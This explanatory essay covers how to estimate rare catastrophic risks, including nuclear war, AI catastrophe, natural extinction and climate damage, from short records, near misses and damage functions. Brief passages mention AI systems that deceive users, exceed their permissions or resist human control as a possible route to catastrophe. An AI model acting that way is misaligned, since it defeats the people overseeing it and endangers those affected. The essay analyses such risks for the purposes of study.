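| Event that has not happened | Counting from | Clear years | Laplace's rule | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war between great powers | 1945, first atomic bombs | 81 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Nuclear war between great powers | 1949, first Soviet test | 77 | 1.3% | 3.8% |
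| Global catastrophe caused by AI | 1956, when AI research got its name | 70 | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| Global catastrophe caused by AI | 2012, breakthrough of deep neural networks | 14 | 6% | 19% |
| Global catastrophe caused by AI | 2022, first widely used chatbots | 4 | 17% | 53% |

Starting the count for nuclear war in 1949 is reasonable, because a nuclear war needs two sides with nuclear weapons, but it hardly changes the estimate. For AI, the choice of starting date changes the estimate twelvefold. The programs of the 1950s could not have caused a catastrophe, so counting from 1956 adds decades that provide no evidence about the risk. If the danger comes from systems more capable than today's, the years since 2022 provide no evidence either, and there is no relevant record yet.

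Tom Davidson met the same difficulty in a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, which used Laplace's rule to estimate when researchers would build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). He found "severe problems" with the calculation and replaced the rule with a family of rules that require the user to state a starting date and an initial probability. The user still chooses these values, but readers can see and dispute them.

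The estimate also depends on the unit of time. If the four years of chatbots count as a single trial, Laplace's rule gives a 33% chance of a catastrophe in the next four years. If they count as four one-year trials, it gives 44%, and with daily trials it gives almost exactly 50%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, trace the difference to the starting assumption. If every yearly chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the probability of getting through the first ten years without a catastrophe is one in eleven, but if every chance per decade is equally likely, it is one in two.

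Sevilla and Erdil's version removes the dependence on units. After T clear years, the chance of another t clear years is

P(no event in the next t years) = 1/(1 + t/T)

This gives a yearly danger of 1/82 for nuclear war and 1/5 for AI. The upper bound does not have this problem, because 48 months without the event and four years without it give the same yearly figure. But Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula still behaves as if the event had already happened once. It therefore overstates the danger when the record is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait before the event.

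All these calculations also assume that the risk is about the same every year. The year of the Cuban Missile Crisis and a quiet year in the 1990s each count as one year without the event. Chatbots have improved so much since 2022 that the record from the early years covers different systems from the ones people use now.

### How much prior knowledge matters

With so little data, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show this with a new contrast agent, a substance that doctors inject before taking X-ray images. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three puts the upper bound on the risk at 1.8%. But the older agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. If doctors initially expect the new agent to be about as safe, and are 95% sure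 that it is less than five times as dangerous, the same data give an upper bound of 0.11%.

AI has no older counterpart to draw evidence from. Suppose one person starts from Laplace's assumption and another thinks the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, with as much confidence as if she had watched one disaster in a thousand years. After four years without a catastrophe, the first person's estimate falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 6, and the second person's from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,004. Their estimates are still far apart, and even after 81 such years they would be at 1 in 83 and 1 in 1,081.

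Using the upper bound as a precaution can backfire. Winkler and colleagues describe Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, who was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. The upper bound on the false-alarm rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, while their best estimate of the rate put it at 5.3%, so the cautious choice made the disorder look less likely. A government that ranked dangers by their upper bounds would make a related mistake by putting the newest technologies at the top simply because they are new.

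### Two hundred thousand years of survival

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used humanity's long survival to put an upper limit on the risk of extinction from all natural causes combined, including unknown ones. Their main figure for the age of *Homo sapiens* is 200,000 years, based on fossils found in Ethiopia. They assumed a constant yearly extinction rate μ, so the probability of surviving for t years is e^(−μt).

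If the annual chance of human extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about one in a million, so any higher rate can be ruled out with near certainty. At 1 in 87,000, the chance of surviving that long would be one in ten, so we can conclude with modest confidence that the true rate is lower. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the second bound to 1 in 870,000, if the danger to earlier human species is a fair guide to the danger to ours.

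Other evidence is consistent with these bounds. Fossils suggest that a typical mammal species has a yearly extinction risk of at most about 1 in 560,000, and the Earth has had 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. By one estimate, very large volcanic eruptions occur every 17,000 years, nearly as often as human extinction could under the strictest bound. But humans survived an exceptionally large eruption 74,000 years ago, so one of that size need not cause extinction, and communities in South Africa seem to have thrived both before and after it.

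The bound covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and man-made climate change. Humans have had nuclear weapons for 0.04% of the 200,000 years and have never before lived with as much carbon dioxide in the air as there is today, so their survival through ice ages is not evidence about whether they will survive either.

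The bound has a limited use for dangers that are only partly natural. For natural diseases to now have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of wiping out humanity, modern conditions such as air travel must have multiplied the old risk at least fourteenfold. That could be true, but anyone who claims it has to explain the increase. If Toby Ord's estimate of existential risk, equivalent to about 1 in 550 a year, is anywhere near right, the bound also implies that nearly all of the danger is man-made.

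### Can survivors trust their own record?

Because nobody can look back on their own extinction, some researchers conclude that survivors will underestimate the dangers they have faced, just as a historian who heard only from sailors who came home would underestimate the risk of shipwreck. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) applies this argument to natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and giant eruptions.

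Suppose 1,000 planets like Earth each have an even chance of a giant eruption over a million years, and intelligent life has a one in ten chance of surviving an eruption. About 500 planets have no eruption, and about 50 of the other 500 are still inhabited at the end. Geologists on the 550 inhabited planets find an eruption in only 50 cases, or 1 in 11. The true chance was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high. The more lethal the event, the larger the distortion. Ćirković and colleagues think historical estimates deserve no confidence at all for an event that kills everyone.

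Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked whether this undermines their bound. If humans needed a long time to develop science, any human scientist would find a long past, however dangerous that past had been. When they modelled the arrival of science as a chance event, the bounds loosened only a little, from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000 and from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. The change is small because, on a very dangerous planet, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so quickly and would find a short past. The bound fails only if science needs almost exactly 200,000 years to develop, which they consider implausible. Some African communities, for instance, were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread elsewhere.

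Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed. He accepts that survivors of a dangerous past will usually find few disasters in it. But survival is itself evidence that the past was not very dangerous, and he shows that the two effects cancel out.

Suppose the inhabitants of a planet look back over eleven periods and find one eruption. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11, and they know that nine eruptions in ten are fatal. Among planets that survive all eleven periods, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as common where the chance is 1 in 2, so the shadow argument is right up to this point. But a planet with that chance has only a 0.14% probability of surviving all eleven periods, compared with 39% if the chance is 1 in 11, a ratio of about 280 to 1. Taken together, the evidence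 favours 1 in 11 by about 70 to 1, exactly as it would if eruptions were never fatal.

Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who was never in danger and studies the Earth from a distance. She has the same geological data as Jack, a human, and should reach the same estimate. Unlike Jill, Jack could not have found a fatal eruption in his past, but Thomas sees no reason why this should change the meaning of the data they share.

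Thomas's argument depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, which is disputed. *Against Anthropic Shadow* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It argues that the shadow appears only under a very specific choice of whom to count as a possible observer, and that it disappears under the self-indication assumption, which treats a person's existence as evidence for possibilities containing more people. Thomas expects his treatment of probability to be controversial. Still, his case is stronger, because the shadow argument requires Jack and Jill to draw different conclusions from the same rocks.

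The dispute matters little for nuclear war. If one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, even the original argument implies that the record understates the danger of nuclear war by only about 0.1%. The dispute would matter a great deal for dangers that leave no survivors, but the record for AI is too short to be much evidence either way.

### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

Small disasters leave records, and statisticians can extrapolate from them to larger ones. Many kinds of disaster roughly follow a power law, in which the frequency of events of at least size x is proportional to x^(−a). The exponent a determines how quickly events become rarer as their size increases. Disasters ten times as large are ten times rarer if a is 1, but only about three times rarer if a is 0.5.

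In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He found that deaths in the larger wars were consistent with a power law with an exponent of about a half. He calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last at least another century before it stood out from the ordinary gaps between large wars. The 81 years so far are therefore weak evidence that such wars have become less likely.

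Suppose, for illustration, that a war killing at least a million people starts once every 40 years. If the frequency of wars follows a power law with an exponent of 0.5, a war killing at least eight billion, 8,000 times as many, would start about once in 3,600 years. With an exponent of 0.6, it would start about once in 8,800 years. A few dozen large wars can't reliably distinguish 0.5 from 0.6, so the estimate is uncertain by more than a factor of two even if the power law holds up to eight billion deaths. With an exponent of 0.5, the formula also implies that a war killing 80 billion people would start about once in 11,300 years, but such a war is impossible because only about eight billion people are alive.

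The survival record sometimes contradicts an extrapolation. Suppose pandemics follow a power law with an exponent of 1, and one that kills 1% of humanity comes once a century. A pandemic that killed everyone would then come once in 10,000 years, and the chance of getting through 200,000 years without one would be about one in 500 million. Either the power law breaks down before it reaches extinction, or prehistoric people were much safer from disease than people are now. Both are plausible, since hunter-gatherers lived in scattered bands that rarely met.

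Extrapolating from smaller disasters to human extinction is likely to fail. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where humans live and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. The last few million people, on remote islands or in the far north, are harder to reach than the first few billion, so a disaster that kills 90% of humanity may be much less than 90% of the way to extinction.

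The extrapolation can also err in the other direction, because the largest disasters may have a different cause from the small ones. The volcanic eruptions that geologists link to mass extinctions, for example, are flood basalts, enormous outpourings of lava that come once every 20 to 30 million years. A count of ordinary explosive eruptions is a poor basis for estimating their frequency. Extrapolation works better for asteroids, since large and small ones follow the same mechanics and astronomers can check the estimates by searching the sky.

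AI and engineered diseases look more like the volcanoes. Influenza spreads well partly because it leaves most of its hosts alive, but someone designing a pathogen might try to make it both contagious and deadly. Accidents with today's AI mostly come from errors and misuse, while the extinction scenario involves systems that resist human control and are capable enough to succeed. Engineers could use a long list of small accidents to prevent more of them, but not to estimate how often such a loss of control would occur. For climate change, extrapolation works for heatwaves and floods, where the cause stays the same as the damage grows, but fails for tipping points, where the cause changes.

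### What near misses add

Great powers have never fought a nuclear war, but they have come close. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm.

Near misses allow researchers to split the yearly danger into two parts:

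chance of war per year = near misses per year × chance that a near miss leads to war

Counting near misses changes the estimate little if none of them led to war. Suppose historians agree on ten near misses in 81 years, or about 0.12 a year. The chance that a near miss leads to war must then be estimated from ten trials with no wars, instead of 81. Laplace's rule gives 1/12 for each near miss, and multiplying by 0.12 gives about 1% a year. The upper bound is about 3.2%. Both figures are almost the same as those from counting years without war, because the calculation still contains no wars.

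Near misses change the estimate only if there is separate evidence of how close each one came. Kennedy put the odds of war in the 1962 crisis at between one in three and even. If he was right, that crisis alone adds between 0.4% and 0.6% a year to the estimated risk of nuclear war when spread over 81 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would lead to extinction. With Kennedy's lower figure, that makes the risk of extinction in 1962 about 1 in 3,000, more than four times their strictest bound for all natural causes. But this result depends on one man's judgement of the odds of war and an assumed chance that war would lead to extinction.

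People can also read the same near miss in opposite ways. Petrov's false alarm showed that Soviet equipment could fail badly, but also that a person in the chain could stop the failure from spreading. Governments keep many near misses secret for decades, so the number on record partly depends on how open their archives are. Governments also learn from near misses. Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, so the danger from then on was probably lower than the crisis suggests.

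Airlines can learn much more from near misses than AI researchers can, because crashes occasionally happen and investigators can work out which kinds of incident tend to precede them. AI researchers can record cases in which a system deceives its users or exceeds its permissions. But because no AI catastrophe has happened, nobody knows how many such cases there would be for each catastrophe, or whether there would be any beforehand.

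### When the calculation itself may be wrong

If the record is empty, scientists can sometimes calculate a probability from theory instead. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out a limit on how small such a probability can usefully be. A safety report that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion gives the chance on the condition that its argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

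P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument contains a serious error, and a one in ten thousand chance of disaster if it does. The possibility of error then contributes a risk of 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million. Adding the report's estimate of one in a billion barely changes this, so the total risk is about a hundred times the published figure. The total would still be about one in ten million if the published figure were one in a trillion.

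An error rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals faced the scrutiny that leading journals do, and studies in which hospital staff got 1–2% of drug doses wrong. They distinguish between errors in the calculation, the model and the underlying theory. In 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield four to eight megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its actual age. He did not know about radioactivity, so checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

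Particle accelerators provided the test case, because some people feared that collisions might produce a form of matter that would convert the whole planet into more of itself. One analysis for an American accelerator used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere was about 0.3%. At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, people feared a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of odds below 10^−40, which is far smaller than the chance of a mistake in any human argument.

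Ord and colleagues name one error that they think physicists did make. The American accelerator had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that its safety case did not account for observer selection, the fact that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Thomas disputes Tegmark and Bostrom's correction for the same reasons he gives against the shadow argument in general. If he is right, the mistake was in the correction, not the safety case. Either way, specialists published a flawed argument about the end of the world, which is what Ord and colleagues warned of.

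If the estimated probability of a disaster is moderate, an error in the argument behind it could just as well mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But an estimate of one in a billion has hardly any room to fall and a great deal of room to rise, so doubt about the argument pushes it upwards. One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping it seems equally likely to do so, and the two imaginary risks cancel.

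The weakest part of the method is the estimate of how likely disaster is if the argument is wrong. Using one in a thousand instead of one in ten thousand, as Ord and colleagues do in their own example, raises the answer to one in a million. They admit that for the collider there is very little basis for choosing any value. The formula therefore shows convincingly that one in a billion is too confident, but the figure it gives instead is mostly judgement.

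Scientists can reduce the problem by finding independent arguments for the same conclusion. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. In the worked case, this reduces the contribution from error from one in ten million to one in ten billion, which is below the calculated risk. Mangano and his colleague Steven Giddings did something similar for the collider. They argued that black holes would evaporate, and that any that didn't would keep an electric charge and so behave differently. They also argued that even stable, uncharged black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

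There is no accepted theory of AI from which to derive even one such argument. Published probabilities of AI catastrophe are mostly expert judgements, and many are above 1%. At that level, if the reasoning is mistaken, the true figure could easily be lower or higher than the estimate.

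## How far can climate damage be put into numbers?

Greenhouse gas emissions raise the temperature, higher temperatures cause damage, and enough damage might threaten whole societies. The physical theory and long data record behind climate science cover only the first of these steps, and physicists can calculate the warming fairly closely. Economists' estimates of the damage differ about tenfold, and there is hardly any evidence on how much damage a society can survive.

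### From emissions to warming

Figures for carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions, CO2 in the air and global temperature are more reliable than most economic statistics. People released a record 38.1 billion tonnes of CO2 from fossil fuels and cement in 2025, according to Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher*, which summarises a review by three scientific networks. The air contained about 53% more CO2 than before industrialisation, and the planet was about 1.43°C warmer.

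Warming is roughly proportional to the total CO2 people have emitted. In *Climate Change 2021: The Physical Science Basis*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimated the ratio at 0.45°C per trillion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. One more year of emissions at the 2025 rate therefore adds a little under 0.02°C. Governments can also use the ratio to convert a temperature limit into a carbon budget.

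Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows if the amount of CO2 in the air doubles and stays there. Each doubling adds about the same amount, so for a concentration of G parts per million and a sensitivity of S the eventual warming is

T = S · ln(G/280) / ln 2

where 280 is the pre-industrial concentration. If CO2 stayed at its 2025 level of about 426 parts per million and nothing else changed, a sensitivity of 3°C would give about 1.8°C of warming.

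In 1979 a panel of American scientists put climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and the range hardly narrowed for forty years. The IPCC's 2021 report gave a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. Scientists narrowed the range by combining evidence from clouds and other physical processes, warming since the nineteenth century, and ancient climates such as the ice ages. Errors in one of these are unlikely to affect the others in the same way.

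In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. On a separate scale, IPCC scientists rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, according to how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. This lets them report a probability while admitting that they have little to support it. The catastrophic outcomes lie outside the likely range, which can exclude up to a third of the probability.

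The American economist Martin Weitzman showed how little we can learn about those outcomes from ordinary data. In *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (2012), he set up three probability distributions that each gave a 50% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 3°C and a 15% chance that it exceeds 4.5°C. The chance of exceeding 6°C was 1.9% with a thin tail and 6.4% with a fat one. For 10°C, it was less than one in a million with the thin tail and 1.4% with the fat one. The IPCC's newer range makes his 15% look too high, but it doesn't show how fat the tail is.

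Future emissions depend on politics and technology, so modellers use scenarios, usually without assigning them probabilities. For years, many studies of severe warming used a scenario called SSP5-8.5. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., a long-standing critic of it, reports in *The Retreat Continues* (2026) that the international project coordinating climate models has now retired it as implausible. SSP5-8.5 assumed 7,380 billion tonnes of CO2 from fossil fuels by 2100. The highest of the new scenarios has 3,438 billion tonnes, and one that assumes current policies continue has 2,528 billion. Using the IPCC's ratio of warming to cumulative CO2 emissions, the drop from the old highest scenario to the new one lowers projected warming by about 1.8°C, which is more than the planet has warmed so far.

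### Two damage functions

Statisticians can count the damage from past weather, though with gaps. Extreme weather cost about $4.7 trillion and killed more than 900,000 people between 1996 and 2025, according to figures from the environmental organisation Germanwatch reported in TASS's *Economic damage from weather-related disasters reaches $4.7 trillion over 30 years*. Germanwatch accepts that such statistics alone cannot show how much of the damage climate change caused.

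Losses can also spread far from the disaster. Floods in Thailand in 2011 disrupted hard disk drive production enough to cause a worldwide shortage, and prices rose by 24–33%, according to the *Note on extreme weather events* (2026) from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors.

To estimate losses in a hotter world, economists use a damage function, a formula that converts a rise in temperature into a loss of economic output. The best known belongs to DICE, a model of the climate and the economy that the American economist William Nordhaus first developed around 1990. In the 2023 version, the share of output lost at T degrees of warming is

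D = 0.003467 · T²

Weitzman thought that a quadratic formula gave implausibly small losses at high temperatures. He kept a squared term and added one with a much larger exponent:

D = 1 − 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

| Warming | Loss of output, DICE-2023 | Loss of output, Weitzman |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 3°C | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| 4°C | 5.5% | 8.9% |
| 5°C | 8.7% | 25% |
| 6°C | 12.5% | 50% |

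No economy has experienced even 2°C of global warming for long, so observations cannot show which curve is right. The choice of curve matters even if warming is expected to be moderate, because policy has to allow for the chance that it will be much higher. A 5% chance of reaching 6°C adds about 0.6% of output to the expected loss under DICE. Under Weitzman's formula it adds 2.5%, almost as much as the whole loss at 3°C. Weitzman proved in his "dismal theorem" that the expected loss can have no limit if the probability distribution has a fat enough tail.

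Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, break down DICE's damage estimate of 3.12% at 3°C. Published estimates of global climate damage account for 1.62 percentage points. The rest, nearly half the total, consists of 1 point from a single study of tipping points and 0.5 points that the modellers added by judgement for whatever the studies left out.

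The coefficient has also grown with each of these revisions. *Dynamic Financial Analysis (DFA) of General Insurers under Climate Change* (2025) lists it as 0.001478 in 1992, 0.00227 in 2016 and 0.003467 in 2023, which raises the loss at 3°C from 1.3% to 2.0% to 3.1%. Barrage and Nordhaus also tested an alternative loss of 9%, taken from Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner's statistical summary of the literature.

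Barrage and Nordhaus attach a "warning label" to the formula outside the range of 1 to 4°C. Their working paper still gave the 12.5% loss at 6°C. The journal version, *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (2024), gives losses only up to 4.5°C, where the figure is 7%, and says the formula is unsuitable above 4°C.

Weitzman's 50%, like the 12.5% estimate, is an informed guess. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020) explains that he set the extra term so that half of output would be lost at 6°C. He mentions a survey of 52 experts whose answers implied that 6°C would trigger about three out of five major tipping points, but they were not asked about output.

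### Evidence from past weather

Newer estimates often come from statistical analysis of whole economies, which avoids the need to list every kind of damage. In *Global Non-linear Effect of Temperature on Economic Production* (2015), Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel compared economic growth within each of 166 countries in hotter and cooler years between 1960 and 2010. Output grew fastest at an average annual temperature of about 13°C. They projected that with high emissions the world economy would be about 23% smaller in 2100 than without further warming.

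Such projections depend on whether heat lowers output temporarily or permanently. Suppose heat reduces output by 0.3% every year. If the economy recovers from each loss before the next, output after 75 years will be 0.3% lower than it would have been without the heat. If the losses are permanent, they accumulate, and output will be about 20% lower.

A few decades of data don't show clearly whether heat affects only the level of output or also its growth. Newell, Prest and Sexton (2021), in *The GDP-Temperature Relationship*, tested 800 versions of the statistical model. Those with effects only on the level of output gave GDP losses of 1–3% by 2100, while those with effects on growth gave anything from a loss of 84% to a gain of 359%. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses several damage functions and has to cap the ones with growth effects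 so that no country gains more than 500% of its GDP in any year, which suggests that those functions are being used far outside the evidence.

Comparisons between countries also miss harm that strikes all of them at once. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig therefore studied changes in global temperature in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024). In the first version of the paper, they estimated that a 1°C rise lowers world GDP by 12%, about six times as much as earlier estimates. In a later version, they put the long-run loss at more than 20%. They attribute the difference from earlier estimates to storms, droughts and other extremes, which follow global temperature more closely than they follow national temperatures.

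This may well be right, but there is only one planet to study. Since 1960, its temperature has departed from the trend by a few tenths of a degree at most, usually for a year or two. Many of those departures came from El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that changes rainfall and harvests in ways that steady warming might not. The method captures damage that other studies miss, but it relies on far fewer independent observations.

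Neal, Newell and Pitman combined the two approaches in *Reconsidering the Macroeconomic Damages of Severe Warming* (2025). According to Altiorem, a library of research on sustainable finance, they added global weather to three existing statistical models covering 169 countries. This raised the average projected loss by 2100 from about 11% to about 40%. Because they used SSP5-8.5, the scenario since retired, the increase is more informative than the 40% figure itself.

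### The retraction of a *Nature* study

Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published *The Economic Commitment of Climate Change* in *Nature* in April 2024. The study used data from about 1,600 regions, and PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) lists the use of regional instead of national data among the study's advances. The study also assumed that a bad year could affect growth for several years afterwards. Kotz and colleagues estimated that by mid-century incomes would be 19% lower than without climate change, even if emissions fell drastically at once. The estimated damage was six times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C.

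In one of two critiques published by *Nature* in August 2025, Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Hsiang, a co-author of the 2015 study, traced much of the result to faulty data from Uzbekistan. *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted* (Woodward and Ballard, 2025) reports that data from 1995 to 1999 had skewed the projections. Without Uzbekistan, the loss in 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%, the same as in the 2015 study.

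Christof Schötz wrote the other critique. Neighbouring regions share much of their weather and many economic shocks, so 1,600 regions provide far fewer than 1,600 independent pieces of evidence. Kotz and colleagues treated the regions as more independent than they were, which made their estimate look more certain than it was.

Kotz and colleagues broadly agreed with the criticisms and corrected both the data and the method, according to Retraction Watch (2025). *Nature* decided that the changes were too large for a correction, so Kotz and colleagues retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. They planned to submit a new version and maintained that the damage still outweighs the cost of cutting emissions, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk* puts the revised mid-century estimate at 17% (range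 6% to 31%).

Pielke argues in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism* that the paper was fatally flawed and its retraction long overdue. The revised estimate and other economists' studies remain, so the error doesn't show that damage will be small. But faulty figures from one country changed a global forecast by a factor of almost three, and *Nature*'s reviewers did not catch them.

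### Central banks' climate scenarios

Central banks were already using the study when it was retracted. In November 2024, the NGFS had adopted the study's damage function for Phase V, the fifth edition of its long-term climate scenarios. Banks and supervisors use these scenarios to examine how climate change and climate policy could affect the financial system. The estimated loss at 3°C by the end of the century rose from 7–14% of GDP to about 30%, according to Altiorem.

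In its statement on the retraction, the NGFS told users to take the problem into account but did not withdraw the scenarios. Most results that describe only the shift away from fossil fuels were unaffected, as were the separate short-term scenarios and the estimates for individual disasters, which came from the previous edition. The NGFS promised a new method for the end of 2026, along with an independent scientific committee. In October 2026 its list of publications did not yet include the new long-term scenarios.

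The retraction did not invalidate several major stress tests, because they had used earlier editions of the scenarios. Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* lists the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Canada as users of Phase II, and the authorities in Hong Kong and Japan as users of Phase IV. The Bank of England's 2022 test estimated that climate risks could reduce the annual profits of banks and insurers by about 10–15% on average.

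A stress test for climate risk can be run without a probability, but it needs a scenario of roughly the right severity, and that severity is uncertain. In 2009 American regulators could base their scenario on past recessions and falls in house prices. A scenario for 3°C of warming has to come from a damage function. The uncertainty can change the test's result, because a bank that survives a 7% loss of output may not survive a 30% loss.

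Supervisors can partly avoid this by looking only a few years ahead. Banque de France (2026) describes four short-term NGFS scenarios, two about the shift away from fossil fuels, one about physical damage and one that combines several risks. They are plausible paths, not forecasts. Bank of England (2026) estimates that if investors suddenly repriced assets to reflect climate risks, the fall in prices could be comparable to those in recent episodes of market stress. Supervisors know how to prepare for this kind of shock, but it has little to do with whether civilisation survives.

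### Tipping points and other omissions

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself, often irreversibly. *Exceeding 1.5°C Global Warming Could Trigger Multiple Climate Tipping Points* (Armstrong McKay et al., 2022) estimated thresholds from past climates, observations and models. Its best estimate for the Greenland ice sheet was 1.5°C of warming, with a range of 0.8 to 3°C. Most of the ice would take thousands of years to melt.

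Coral reefs may be the first system to tip. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, led by the University of Exeter, put the threshold for warm-water reefs at about 1.2°C of warming (range 1.0 to 1.5°C). The planet has already passed 1.2°C, and repeated mass bleaching since 2023 supports the estimate.

Scientists disagree more about the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north towards Europe. Armstrong McKay and colleagues put its threshold between 1.4 and 8°C of warming. *Continued Atlantic Overturning Circulation Even Under Climate Extremes* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) found that the circulation weakened but did not collapse completely in any of 34 climate models. *Shutdown of Northern Atlantic Overturning After 2100* (Drijfhout and colleagues, 2025) looked further ahead and found that the deep northern part shut down in all nine high-emission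 simulations it examined. These two results conflict less than they seem to, because a weak circulation can continue after its deep northern part has stopped.

The chain from emissions to damage is therefore much weaker for tipping points than for gradual warming. Simon Dietz and colleagues (2021), whose study adds one percentage point to the loss in DICE, combined eight tipping points in one model. In that model, a slowdown of the Atlantic circulation slightly reduces total damage because it cools countries that are otherwise warming. This result follows if only temperature matters, but a slowdown would also shift the rainfall that farmers in Africa and Asia depend on.

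DICE calculates climate damage from the global temperature alone. It leaves out how fast the temperature changes, although a city has more time to adapt to 3°C of warming over three centuries than over one. Barrage and Nordhaus say the studies behind their estimate generally omit extreme events, biodiversity loss, ocean acidification and social unrest. Some of these effects could make warming catastrophic.

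Sea-level rise can be quantified even though it continues for centuries after the emissions that cause it. Down To Earth reports that emissions up to 2050 under current policies could commit the world to another 30 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2300, and emissions up to 2090 to 80 centimetres. Engineers can plan for this and raise defences in stages as new measurements come in. Nobody has comparable figures for how a government copes when harvests fail in several countries in the same year.

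The growth assumptions matter even more than the omissions. DICE assumes that climate damage does not affect the paths of population and technology, so population approaches 10.8 billion however hot the planet becomes. If output per person would otherwise grow by 1.5% a year, it would roughly triple in 75 years. A 12.5% loss would still leave people 2.7 times as rich as now, and even Weitzman's 50% loss would leave them about 1.5 times as rich.

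*Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) also objects that DICE cannot produce an economic collapse, however large the damage. A steeper damage function would not fix this, because the equations always return the economy to a single stable path. DICE is therefore reasonable for comparing carbon taxes, but its results are not evidence that collapse won't happen.

### The dispute over catastrophic warming

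*Climate Endgame* (2022), by Luke Kemp and colleagues, called for much more research on the worst outcomes of climate change. They argued that warming could combine with famine, war and disease, and leave societies less able to recover from other disasters. In one scenario of high emissions and population growth, about 2 billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature of at least 29°C in 2070, compared with about 30 million when they wrote. They presented the paper as a research agenda and did not estimate the probability of collapse.

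Matthew Burgess, Pielke and Justin Ritchie replied in *Catastrophic Climate Risks Should Be Neither Understated Nor Overstated* (2022). They agreed that catastrophic risks deserve study but objected that research already relied too heavily on implausibly high emissions. Later events have partly supported them. Pielke reports that the modellers have retired SSP3-7.0, the scenario used for the estimate of 2 billion people, along with SSP5-8.5.

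Lower emissions make extreme warming less likely but do not rule it out. Eventual warming is proportional to climate sensitivity, so concentrations that would cause 2.8°C of warming at a sensitivity of 3°C would cause about 4.7°C at a sensitivity of 5°C. A sensitivity that high is improbable, since it is at the top of the IPCC's very likely range, but an engineer would not ignore a chance of a few per cent that a bridge would fail. Kemp and colleagues have good reason to want such cases studied.

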